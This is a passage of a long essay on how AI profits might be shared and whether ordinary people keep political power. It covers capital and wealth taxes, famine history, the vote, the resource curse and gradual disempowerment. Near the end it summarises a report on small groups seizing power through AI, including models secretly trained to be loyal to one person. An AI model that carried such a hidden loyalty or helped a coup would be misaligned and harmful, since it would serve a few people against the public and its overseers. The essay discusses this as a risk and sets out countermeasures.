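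Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause in 2020. An AI company would sign a contract that obliged it, at least on paper, to give away part of its profits if they exceeded a very high threshold, for instance 1 percent of the world's economic output (currently over $1 trillion a year). If a company earned $1 trillion above the threshold and had promised 20 percent of the excess, it would give away about $25 for each person in the world.

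Companies might agree to this now because they probably won't have to pay. But a company that doesn't sign would have more money to invest than one that does, and a company that signs might later try to change the terms. OpenAI originally capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything more going to its nonprofit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, and the nonprofit received about a quarter of the company's shares instead.

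### Who bears a tax on capital?

Even if AI owners pay a tax, they may not bear its cost. Trammell and Patel, like Restrepo, expect nearly all income to go to the owners of machines once automation is complete. They argue that a global tax on capital, with higher rates for richer people, is then "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that workers would end up paying this tax, and he says the same of a compute tax. Investors who insist on a certain return after tax would build fewer machines until the remaining ones earned enough to provide that return, and workers with less equipment would earn less. A global tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

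His argument works well in the economy from the second section, where 100 workers and 100 units of capital produce $10,000 a day, and each worker and each unit of capital earns $50. Suppose investors won't accept less than that. With a 20 percent tax on capital income, each unit has to earn $62.50 before tax to leave investors $50. They let the stock shrink to 64 units, which lowers output to $8,000 and the wage to $40. The tax raises $800. If the government gives it all to the workers, each gets $8 and ends up with $48, $2 less than before the tax.

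This objection can matter more when workers earn only a small part of total income. Suppose workers receive 10 percent of income instead of half, but machines still make them more productive. Then a 20 percent tax eventually shrinks the economy by 87 percent, and wages fall by the same proportion, because the economy depends so heavily on machines that a small change in investors' returns has a huge effect. The full decline would take a long time, since investors would have to let most of their machines wear out.

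The effect on wages reverses if machines simply replace people and the economy is short of land or energy. In Korinek and Suh's model of this case, a worker earns what it costs to rent a machine that does the same job. If investors need $40 a day from the machine after tax, a 20 percent tax raises its rent to $50, and the worker can charge $50 too. The mechanism Albrecht describes therefore helps workers in this case. Owners of land and energy lose income, because fewer machines means less demand for what they sell. Output also falls. If land and energy receive 20 percent of income, the tax eventually reduces output by nearly 60 percent.

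| How machines affect workers | Effect of a 20% capital tax on wages |
|---|---|
| Make them more productive; workers get half of income | Fall 20% |
| Make them more productive; workers get a tenth of income | Fall 87% |
| Replace them; land or energy is scarce | Rise 25% |
| Replace them; nothing is scarce | No change, but the economy grows more slowly |

These are long-run effects, before the government pays out the revenue, and they assume investors always insist on the same return. Albrecht notes that the return might have to rise as investment gets more expensive. That is true of AI today, because chipmakers can't keep up with demand. While chips are scarce, a moderate tax on AI profits would probably come mostly out of owners' rents and leave the number of data centers about the same.

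Albrecht mainly disputes that the economy will reach a point where workers earn almost nothing. He notes that AI hardware quickly becomes obsolete and may lose 30 percent of its value each year. If investors also want a 3 percent profit, machines would have to earn 33 percent of their value a year, however many there were. He thinks capital's share of income will more likely rise to perhaps 60 or 70 percent and stop there. ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Cited in The New York Times on AI Tax Proposals* describes his view as applying as long as AI "has not fully displaced human labor". Trammell has since become less certain too. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, he calls the usual argument that labor's share must collapse "too quick", because people may want some things only from other people.

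Albrecht's argument is therefore a good reason to avoid heavy taxes on ordinary investment now, while AI still makes many workers more productive. It applies much less well if AI has replaced workers and is competing with them for energy, which is when people would most need help. Trammell and Patel accept that taxing capital would then slow growth more than it does today, because growth would depend on investment. They think limiting inequality is worth the slower growth.

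In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel argues that if everyone is getting richer, "who is getting richer faster is, at most, a secondary concern". This is true of goods that companies can easily make more of, but not of scarce land or energy, because those who get richer faster can outbid everyone else for them.

### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on what would have been the first American tax on billionaires' net worth. Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time tax of 5 percent on the net worth of every billionaire who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. Most of the money would have gone to health care. Billionaires could have paid in five yearly installments for an extra charge, according to Ballotpedia's *California billionaire's tax qualifies for the November ballot*.

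California voters rejected the billionaire tax by 52.9 to 47.1 percent in the November 9 count, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). The main committee against the tax raised more than $333 million, including over $100 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, according to Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). It bans new state taxes on personal property such as shares, business holdings and intellectual property. Billionaires provided most of the money for that campaign too, about $159 million, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026).

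At the same election where they rejected Proposition 40's billionaire tax, Californians approved a tax on high incomes, according to *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (Hwang, Yu and Kuang, 2026). But an income tax does not cover gains on assets that owners never sell. The union behind Proposition 40 plans to try again in 2028, according to LAist's *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax* (2026), and would now have to change the state constitution again.

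Some billionaires had already left. Brin and his co-founder Larry Page started moving away before the January 1 cutoff, which was meant to stop people from avoiding the tax by leaving later. The California Budget & Policy Center expected opponents to challenge the cutoff in court. Mark Zuckerberg agreed to stay for eight years in a deal that would give him non-voting Meta shares, which he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

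Economists disagreed about whether the state would have gained. A paper from the Hoover Institution estimated that the tax would raise only $30 billion, partly because nearly 30 percent of the wealth it covered had already left the state. The paper also estimated that California would lose $38.9 billion overall once departing billionaires stopped paying income tax. Another paper, co-written by one of the measure's drafters, estimated that the tax could raise about $100 billion and found that California's billionaires pay only about $3.2 billion a year in state income tax.

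The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Hoover's figures imply that the state would lose about $69 billion in income tax. If the other paper is right about what billionaires pay now, that is more than all of them together would pay in 21 years. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and to reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. On those numbers, California would probably have come out ahead for decades, though the office did not include every possible effect on the economy.

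A national tax would be harder to escape than a state tax, because a billionaire can move from California to Nevada without leaving the country. The United States taxes its citizens wherever they live, and when wealthy people give up their citizenship, it generally taxes them as if they had sold everything they own. Most other countries tax only residents, so they would have more trouble keeping billionaires from leaving.

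### Moving profits and companies abroad

A company can move its profits without moving its owners or its data centers. Suppose an AI company makes $10 billion a year in profit from customers in Europe. It transfers the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a country with no corporate tax, then pays the subsidiary $8 billion a year to use the model. Only $2 billion of profit remains for Europe to tax. Shifting profits this way is easier with AI models than with factories. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* treats the extra profit from owning a model as free to move wherever the servers are, while robots stay where they work.

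The global minimum tax should limit how much companies can save by shifting profits to low-tax countries. More than 135 countries agreed in 2021 that large multinational companies should pay at least 15 percent tax on their profits in each country where they operate. If a company pays 5 percent in one country, its home country can collect the other 10. If the home country doesn't, other countries where the company does business can.

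But in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from both backup rules. The United States has its own minimum tax on foreign profits, but its rate is slightly lower and it lets companies combine profits from high-tax and low-tax countries. A country can still collect the full 15 percent on profits that an American company reports there, but it can no longer use the backup rules to tax profits that the company reports in a tax haven. Most of the largest AI companies are American, so the 15 percent minimum is weakest for the companies with the highest AI profits.

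Trammell and Patel expect capital to become even harder to tax. An investor can't easily move a finished data center, but can build the next one somewhere else. If investments earn 5 percent a year and the investor puts all the profits into a country with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much of the capital as the first in about a decade. If AI raises the return to 100 percent, this takes less than a year. Robot-run factories also wouldn't need to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel therefore think countries would have to agree on a tax, though a country that stayed out might grow so fast that the others could no longer pressure it.

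A public fund would be better protected against profit shifting than a tax on profits. If the fund owned half of the parent company, it would own half of every subsidiary, including one that held all the profits in a tax haven. To avoid this, companies would have to move the parent abroad. Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that Sanders's bill would drive AI companies offshore. Under the bill, a company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. These rules would do less to stop founders from starting their next AI company in another country.

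## Whether societies have tolerated mass deprivation

A cap on AI's energy use or a tax on its owners protects people only if a government adopts it. Noah Smith expects governments to step in, because societies "seem not to allow" a few people to own everything while everyone else dies. For him to be right, people must see the harm and know its cause, and those who suffer must be able to make their government act. The government must also be able to help, and must do so before it is too late.

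### Famines and democracy

The best evidence for Smith's view comes from the economist Amartya Sen, who argues in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has ever had a substantial famine. China's famine of 1958–61 killed nearly 30 million people, and the government kept the policies that caused it for three years. China had no opposition parties or free newspapers to attack those policies.

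Famines mostly kill poor people, so a government can prevent deaths by giving them an income to buy food, for instance through public jobs. Sen thinks this is easy for any government that seriously tries, and that elected governments have to try because the opposition and the press would punish them otherwise. India had famines until the end of British rule but, in Sen's view, none after it became a democracy.

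The last of those famines, which killed between 2 and 3 million people in Bengal in 1943, resembles what Smith fears from AI. In his 1981 book *Poverty and Famines*, Sen estimated that Bengal's rice supply that year was only about 5 percent below its recent average, and higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. But war spending had raised incomes in Calcutta, and farm laborers could not afford the prices city buyers would pay. Other scholars, including the historian Mark Tauger, think the harvest was much worse than Sen's figures suggest.

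Sen blames the Bengal famine partly on British officials who faced no pressure from a parliament, according to ThePrint. Bengal had an elected provincial government, but most adults couldn't vote for it, and Britain controlled the war economy.

The most serious challenge to Sen's rule comes from the Indian state of Bihar, which suffered a severe drought in 1966–67. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) reports that the death rate there rose from a normal level of about 10 per thousand people to 13.9 in 1967. In a population of about 50 million, that would mean nearly 200,000 extra deaths. In the worst areas, laborers ate about 1,200 calories a day and farmers about 1,800. Myhrvold-Hanssen argues that this was a famine by Sen's own criteria, though Sen does not count it as one.

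Bihar's voters reacted by voting out the ruling Congress party in early 1967, and the new state government declared a famine that April. The election seems to have worked as Sen would predict, but only after many people had gone hungry for months.

Maharashtra, another Indian state, did better in the drought of 1972–73. Myhrvold-Hanssen lists the case as a second possible exception, while Sen counts it as a success. At the peak, the state employed nearly 5 million people on public works, the remedy Sen recommends.

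Sudan had competitive elections and a free press in 1986–89, yet a severe famine struck the south. Myhrvold-Hanssen points out that southerners had too few seats in parliament and that newspapers largely ignored them. Civil war had also kept many southern districts from voting. A democracy can apparently let a minority starve if the majority doesn't care about them.

It isn't always clear which countries Sen's rule covers. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) argued that Zimbabwe was democratic enough to count, even though its government harassed journalists. The rule explains very little if its defenders can exclude any country that has a famine as not really democratic. But even with Bihar and Sudan as exceptions, democracies have a far better record on famine than dictatorships and colonies.

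### Slow deprivation gets less attention

Democracies have been much worse at ending ordinary hunger than at preventing the sudden mass starvation that Sen's rule covers. Myhrvold-Hanssen reports that more than half a century after India's independence, 53 percent of its children under five were malnourished. Newspapers report less on hunger that stays the same from year to year.

This neglect can kill more people than a famine. Jean Drèze and Sen calculated in their 1989 book *Hunger and Public Action* that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause more extra deaths every eight years than China's great famine did.

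AI could cause sudden or gradual deprivation. If the price of energy rose fivefold in a year, everyone would notice. If people could afford 2 percent less energy each year, no single year would look like a disaster, but after about 35 years they would have half as much.

People would also have to work out what was making them poorer. Experts disagree about how much of the rise in PJM's capacity prices comes from data centers, even though PJM publishes detailed records of its auctions. Falling wages would be harder to explain, and politicians could blame immigrants, foreign trade or each other.

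### Ireland in the 1840s

The British government knew about the Irish famine. A disease ruined much of the potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. Newspapers in Dublin and London described the results in detail, and members of Parliament debated them. About a million of Ireland's 8.5 million people died, and at least another million left.

Ireland went on exporting food during the famine. The historian Austin Bourke estimated that it exported 513,000 tons of grain in 1845, 284,000 in 1846 and 146,000 in 1847. Grain imports grew from 28,000 tons in 1845 to about 900,000 in 1847, when they far exceeded exports.

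Historians disagree about how much the exports mattered. Cormac Ó Gráda points out that the 430,000 tons of grain exported in 1846 and 1847 were small compared with the loss of some 20 million tons of potatoes. A ton of grain has roughly four times the calories of a ton of potatoes, so keeping all the exported grain would have replaced less than a tenth of the loss. Christine Kinealy puts more weight on exports and notes that Ireland also shipped out large amounts of livestock and butter. Most of the imported corn did not arrive until 1847, so a ban on exports in the autumn of 1846 could have saved lives that winter even if it could not have ended the famine.

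Many of the dead could not have bought the grain even if it had stayed, because laborers had grown potatoes to eat and earned very little cash. They needed money or free food.

The British government showed in 1847 that it could provide free food during the Irish famine. By July its soup kitchens were feeding about 3 million people a day, at a total cost of under £2 million. It then closed them and left relief to be funded by local taxes in Ireland, where many districts were bankrupt, and people continued to die for several more years.

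The British treasury spent £7 million to £10 million on the Irish famine, depending on what one counts, and originally meant about half of it as loans. A few years later, Britain spent nearly £70 million on the Crimean War. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that half that amount, spent in Ireland in the worst years, would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives.

During the Great Famine, Ireland had 105 of the 658 seats in the House of Commons, but fewer than 2 percent of its people could vote, and the starving were not among them. The historian Peter Gray describes a weak government facing British taxpayers hostile to more spending on Ireland. Many officials also believed that generous relief would make the Irish lazy and let landlords avoid their responsibilities. So the government answered to voters who mostly lived in Britain and would have had to pay for the relief.

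### India in the 1870s

The famine Smith mentions in his essay began after the monsoon failed in southern India in 1876. Estimates of deaths by 1878 range from about 5 million to 10 million. In *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001), the historian Mike Davis reports that merchants exported a record 6.4 million hundredweight of Indian wheat in 1877–78, or about 320,000 tons. That was enough to give a pound a day for a year to 2 million of the more than 50 million people affected by the famine.

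The government of India spent about 83 million rupees, roughly £8 million at the time, on relief in the areas it ruled. At one stage, men doing heavy labor on relief projects received a daily wage of a pound of grain and a small coin. Doctors protested that this was too little to live on, and the authorities in Madras eventually raised the wage.

When the same government faced a drought in Bihar three years earlier, in 1873–74, an official named Richard Temple imported nearly half a million tons of rice from Burma, and very few people died. His superiors and the British press attacked him for extravagance. In 1877 the government sent Temple to Madras to keep costs down, and he introduced the one-pound ration.

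Davis blames British policy for most of the deaths. Another historian, Tirthankar Roy, gives more weight to poor information and the difficulty of moving food, and notes that famines became rarer after 1900, while Britain still ruled India. This decline also weakens Sen's claim that democracy ended famines. The economists Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson found that failed rains killed fewer people in districts with railways, probably because merchants could bring food in. Trade can therefore protect people whose harvest fails, but only if they still have money to buy food.

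Indians could not vote for the government that made these decisions. It answered to a minister in London, and in 1878 it passed a law that let it punish Indian-language newspapers for criticizing it.

The famines in Ireland and India show that a government can see mass starvation, have the means to reduce it, and still let it happen. They are much weaker evidence about countries where the people at risk can vote. A country without its own AI companies may be in a position closer to Ireland's, because data center operators in the United States or China could outbid its citizens for fuel and food, and those citizens cannot vote in either country.

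### Why the rich let others vote

The vote has protected people from famine, but for most of history few people had it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that European elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution.

Suppose one rich person has $900 a day and nine poor people have $10 each. If the poor revolt, they destroy half of everything and divide the remaining $495, so each gets $55. To prevent this, the rich person could promise each of them an extra $45 a day, which would cost $405 and leave the rich person with $495.

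But suppose the poor can organize a revolt only one year in ten. Once the danger passes, the rich person has no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this. They would get $55 a day for a year and then go back to $10, so they would do better to revolt while they can. Giving them the vote solves the problem, because they can then tax the rich every year. In the model, elites can avoid sharing power if the threat of revolt is constant, because they have to keep paying anyway. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany created a welfare state in the 1880s without becoming a democracy.

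The result depends on how much the poor would gain from a revolt. If it destroyed 95 percent of everything, each poor person would end up with $5.50, and the rich person would not need to offer them anything. AI could reduce the threat of revolt in this way if the rich no longer needed workers or soldiers.

Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory in 2014 with data on European countries from 1820 to 1938. They looked at revolutions in neighboring countries, which would frighten a government that had not caused them. Comparing unrest and reform within a single country would have been less reliable, because the same problems might cause both. Countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions nearby, even allowing for other explanations such as economic growth.

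Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found a similar effect within England. Farm workers rioted across the countryside in 1830–31, burning haystacks and smashing threshing machines. Among 244 constituencies, those with more riots within 10 kilometers elected more supporters of reform in 1831. A bill to extend the right to vote had passed a key stage in the House of Commons by one vote before that election, and its successor passed the same stage by 136 votes afterward.

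The rioters gained little from the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote mainly to middle-class men and left out about four in five men and all women. Two years later, the new Parliament made relief for the poor much harsher. This reformed Parliament also governed Ireland during the famine.

In a 2015 study of many countries, Acemoglu, Robinson and two colleagues found that becoming a democracy eventually raised tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16 percent, but they found no reliable fall in inequality. Voters might therefore protect people from starvation while AI owners keep getting richer.

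### When governments have taxed the rich heavily

*Taxing the Rich* (2016), by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, covers 20 countries over two centuries and finds no pattern of voters taxing the rich more when inequality grew. This suggests that if AI increased inequality, higher taxes on the rich would not automatically follow. Extending the vote also made little difference to these taxes. In Britain before the First World War, the richest tenth owned about nine tenths of all wealth, yet the top income tax rate was only about 8 percent.

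Mass war made a much bigger difference to top tax rates. The top American income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918. France's rose from 2 percent to 50 percent in about five years. Countries that stayed out of the First World War raised their rates much less.

Scheve and Stasavage think governments taxed the rich heavily during the world wars more because voters thought it fair than because governments needed money. Governments were forcing ordinary men to fight while factory owners profited from the war, so voters wanted the rich to make a sacrifice too. Earlier wars that needed money but not millions of soldiers did not lead to such high taxes. The argument became less persuasive as memories of the world wars faded, and top tax rates fell.

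Supporters of an AI tax could make a similar argument about fairness, as Bernie Sanders already does when he says AI companies built their models from everyone's knowledge. No one knows whether voters will find this argument as persuasive as the claims of returning soldiers.

This history gives more reason to doubt that societies will equalize incomes than that they will keep people alive. Rich democracies built most of their welfare states in peacetime and now spend about a fifth of their national income on pensions, health care and other benefits. Smith could fairly cite this as evidence that societies look after people who can't earn a living. But most of the money comes from broad taxes on wages and spending rather than from the rich. If AI pushes wages down, governments would have to rely on the rich to an extent that voters have rarely demanded outside a major war.

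### Acting in time

The government opened soup kitchens in Ireland after the deadliest winter of the famine, although it had known for months that the potato crop had failed. It had first tried to employ people on public works, but many were too weak to earn enough to eat.

Modern governments can move much faster. The United States declared a national emergency over Covid-19 on March 13, 2020. Two weeks later, President Trump signed a law that gave most adults $1,200 and greatly increased unemployment benefits. The first payments arrived in April. A government that did the same when AI destroyed jobs could prevent most of the hardship.

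Such help may not last, though. In 2021 Congress temporarily expanded payments to families with children, and child poverty fell to 5.2 percent, the lowest rate on record by the Census Bureau's broader measure. Congress let the expansion expire, and the rate rose to 12.4 percent in 2022. The pandemic was also sudden, affected everyone and had an obvious cause, whereas a slow fall in wages might not produce such an emergency.

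### What Americans say they want

Most Americans support sharing AI's profits, at least when a poll describes the idea in one sentence. The polling company Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 adults about making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Verasight told half of them that the idea came from Sanders and the other half only that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64 percent with Sanders's name and 69 percent without it. Among Republicans, support was 48 percent with his name and 59 percent without it, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

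The question did not mention that existing shareholders would lose half the value of their investment, and the published results include no option for people who were unsure. Support was lower in another June poll that let people choose from a list of AI policies. The most popular policy, a tax paid out to the public as a dividend, got 39.9 percent support, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). Only 8.7 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing.

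A much larger survey, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), covers 79 economic policies, including ideas like these. Respondents read a short argument for and against each policy, then had to choose a side. Supporters outnumbered opponents on 61 of the policies. Help for workers, such as retraining, was much more popular than new taxes or public ownership. CSAIP wants AI's gains to reach everyone, so it had no obvious reason to make taxes look unpopular.

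People's own interests may matter too. *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports on a 2026 poll by JUST Capital, a nonprofit that ranks companies by how they treat workers and the public.

Opposition to data centers has grown quickly. In a September poll by AP-NORC, a research center, and the University of Chicago, 53 percent of Americans were very or extremely concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI*). People also worried that data centers would raise electricity prices, and they supported regulating the centers (Labow, 2026, *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI*). A Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building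 new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

These opinions may not be firm. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that the Pew Research Center also found views had become more negative since January, but many people were unsure or knew little about data centers. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a September poll by the progressive group Navigator in which most people wanted to slow or stop data center construction. Only 16 percent named AI as a policy priority, though that was more than twice as many as in December. The cost of living and jobs ranked far higher, so politicians might act sooner if voters came to blame AI for those problems.

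### How Americans voted in November 2026

On November 3, voters sided against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers, including five complete bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month pauses. They defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement to review certain large projects.

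These votes are much stronger evidence than a poll because many of them have legal force, but they don't show what the whole country would choose. Residents often petition for such measures where they already oppose a project, and 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio. Local bans also protect the town that passes them more than they limit AI, since a developer can build elsewhere.

Data centers also became an issue in Ohio's Senate race. Trapnell reports that Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, called the Republican senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him. Husted lost despite having tried, unsuccessfully, to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act in September. But Democrats did well across the country, so the result may have had little to do with data centers.

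Voters were more divided about taxing the rich. California's billionaire tax, Proposition 40, failed after its opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times what its supporters spent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*).

The tax lost partly because of money and partly because Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, opposed it from the start, as did the state's largest teachers' union. In June, the union behind the measure offered to cut the rate from 5 percent to 2 percent, but Newsom's office still called the tax fundamentally flawed, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026).

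Taxes on high incomes did better in other states. ABC News reports that Washington voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado voters approved an 8.4 percent rate on income above the same level. Opponents spent far less in those states. Legislatures in Hawaii, Maine and Rhode Island also approved new taxes on people who earn more than $1 million.

None of these votes was about protecting people from AI or preventing starvation. Voters who rejected a wealth tax in an ordinary year might accept one in an emergency. But AI owners would have far more money to spend opposing it, and $378 million is about 0.01 percent of what Alphabet alone was worth in April.

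## Whether people could still make governments act once their labor is not needed

The governments in the previous section all needed people to grow food, pay taxes and fight wars. Rulers who neglected too many people lost workers, revenue and soldiers. If AI could replace all three, the good record of democracies on famine would be a weaker guide to the future, because it comes from a time when neglecting people also harmed their rulers.

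*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments' dependence on human labor may have done more than elections to keep them serving their people. Nobody can test this directly, since no state has ever managed without human labor.

### Workers, soldiers and taxpayers

Schooling is one way people benefit when a government needs workers. Suppose it costs a government $50,000 to educate a child, who then earns $500,000 more over a lifetime and pays a fifth of that in tax. The government gets back $100,000, so even a selfish ruler would build the school. If AI cuts the gain in earnings to $100,000, the government gets back only $20,000. It would then build schools only if voters demanded them or if it feared an uneducated population more than an educated one.

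Workers can also put pressure on a government by striking. In August 1980, strikes that spread from the shipyards of Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union. A strike would achieve much less in a country where AI ran the ports and power stations.

Poland's government needed soldiers who would obey when it used the army to crush the Solidarity union at the end of 1981. Soldiers sometimes refuse, as they did in August 1991, when hard-line communists tried to take over the Soviet Union. The special forces the plotters were counting on would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Autonomous weapons would carry out the orders of whoever controlled them, unless their makers had designed them to reject illegal ones. AI could also help a government find the organizers of a protest before it started.

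New weapons have changed who holds power before. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) notes that bronze was so scarce that a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. An army of drones would put rulers back in roughly the position of the chariot elite.

Taxes give people influence too, because a government that wants their money often has to offer something in return. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes an experiment in an Indonesian district where people monitored officials more closely when the experiment emphasized taxes, but not when it emphasized a windfall. In surveys in 15 African countries, people noticed less tax collection and demanded less democracy where governments received more money from natural resources. But Ross calls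 the evidence from comparing whole countries "somewhat fragile".

About three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from labor. If most of it came from AI companies instead, those companies could threaten to move abroad or invest less, while ordinary people would have nothing to withhold.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine compare a government funded by AI income to one funded by oil. Countries with valuable natural resources often have worse governments and poorer people than one would expect, which economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. One explanation is that rulers who can sell natural resources gain little from making their people productive.

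Drago and Laine use "intelligence curse" to mean that AI would give governments and companies a reason to stop investing in people. They don't think a preference for human workers would prevent this. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but the government would no longer earn anything by paying for one.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. If the corporate share rose toward those oil shares, they would take it as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. But Norway is one of the best-governed countries, so a high share is a warning and doesn't settle what will happen.

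Some writers expect AI income to weaken people's influence over governments more than oil income does, for two reasons. Oil states still need people to run the government and protect its rulers, and AI could eventually do both. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which is why Saudi Arabia is now trying to develop other industries. A government that lived on AI income would have no such reason to make its people productive again.

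Another weakness of the comparison is that an oil well keeps making money for whoever controls it, while AI companies have to keep spending to stay ahead of each other. Competition may pass most of the gains on to their customers and to the owners of land and energy. But a government could tax land and energy instead, without becoming any more dependent on people's work.

### Gradual disempowerment

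Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of society without a coup or a rebellion by AI. They think the economy, the state and culture could each drift away from what people want, and that each would make the others drift faster.

The economy mostly makes what people want because people have money to spend. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of American GDP, and workers receive about 60 percent of the country's income. If wages disappeared, companies would earn more by supplying data centers and AI owners than by supplying ordinary people. The state would also need people less, for the reasons above.

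Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Until now, an idea could spread only if people repeated it, so beliefs that badly harmed their followers tended to die out with them. AI can write stories, recommend news and keep people company, so ideas could spread because they suit AI systems or the companies that run them, even if they hurt the people who hear them.

If AI companies grow rich by replacing workers, they could spend more on lobbying against taxes and on persuading the public that limits on AI would be foolish. Weaker rules would then let them replace more workers and grow richer still. Money already matters in such fights. For example, opponents of California's billionaire tax outspent its supporters more than ten to one.

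This is a problem for any plan to support people with taxes on AI. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a government replaces employers as the source of everyone's income, it gains power over people who are losing their power over it, and could threaten to cut off payments to anyone who protested. They favor taxing AI and limiting what it may own, but expect such measures to work "mostly as stopgaps", because companies and countries gain more by avoiding them as AI becomes more valuable.

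The paper does not estimate how fast any of this would happen, and the steps it describes are tendencies that people could resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. Mass unemployment might interrupt that progress if companies lost their customers or voters turned against AI while they still had influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that people may not notice in time, since the economy could grow quickly and most people could live well for years. People might realize how little influence they had left only when land and energy became too expensive.

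### Seizing power with only a few people

Governments could also suddenly stop needing people. A coup today takes many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them may refuse. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways that AI could let a small group seize power without their help. A president or general could replace people with AI that obeyed only one person. Someone at an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to them, then wait for the army to buy those models. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons better than anyone else.

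Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier overall. A coup leader would need fewer people to cooperate, but software could enforce rules on who may give orders, so a general couldn't send robots to the capital without permission. The result would depend on who wrote the rules and who could change them.

As noted in the first section, Noah Smith thinks AI owners are unlikely to overthrow governments with robot armies. He may well be right as long as armies consist mainly of people. The Forethought report suggests using that time to train AI to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, and make sure that no single group has the best AI to itself. A cap or a tax would give people little protection after a successful coup. A public fund that held half the votes in every AI company might restrain the founders, but a president who wanted to control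 the companies would be tempted to take over the fund.

### What oil has done to democracy

Oil seems to help dictatorships survive. Ross looked at the 64 countries that were authoritarian in 1960 and 50 more that were authoritarian when they later became independent. The more oil income a country had, the less likely it was to become democratic, and none with a very high oil income had successfully done so. An analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil was bad for democracy.

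The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute the link between oil and dictatorship. Using data back to 1800, they compared countries with their own past instead of with each other, and the link mostly disappeared. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil became a problem for democracy only around 1980, after governments had taken over their oil industries from foreign companies and started to collect most of the profits. When they looked separately at the years after 1980 in Haber and Menaldo's data, the link reappeared. Ross is reviewing a dispute he took part in, but his explanation fits the idea that the money has to reach the government before it can free the government from depending on its people.

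Oil's effect on countries that are already democracies is much less clear. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no effect, and others find that it can help destroy democracies in poor and middle-income countries. There are too few oil-rich democracies to be sure. Venezuela was one for decades, with generous public spending, before it became a dictatorship this century.

Windfalls also have subtler effects in democracies. Local politicians in the United States, Brazil and Argentina stayed in office longer when their governments received oil money or similar transfers. One study found that dictatorships used extra non-tax income to spend more on social programs, while democracies used it to tax their elites less. If AI income had the same effect, a democracy might keep its elections and still fail to share the gains.

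The oil evidence is therefore more worrying for China than for the United States. AI income could help an authoritarian government stay in power, much as oil has, but this research does not show that an old, rich democracy would collapse.

Public ownership of AI companies may weaken a country's institutions. A study of five oil-producing former Soviet countries found that oil weakened institutions only where the government dominated the industry. That could be a reason for governments to tax private AI companies rather than own them. But Norway's institutions have stayed strong even though its government owns two thirds of the national oil company, Equinor.

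### Why some oil states share

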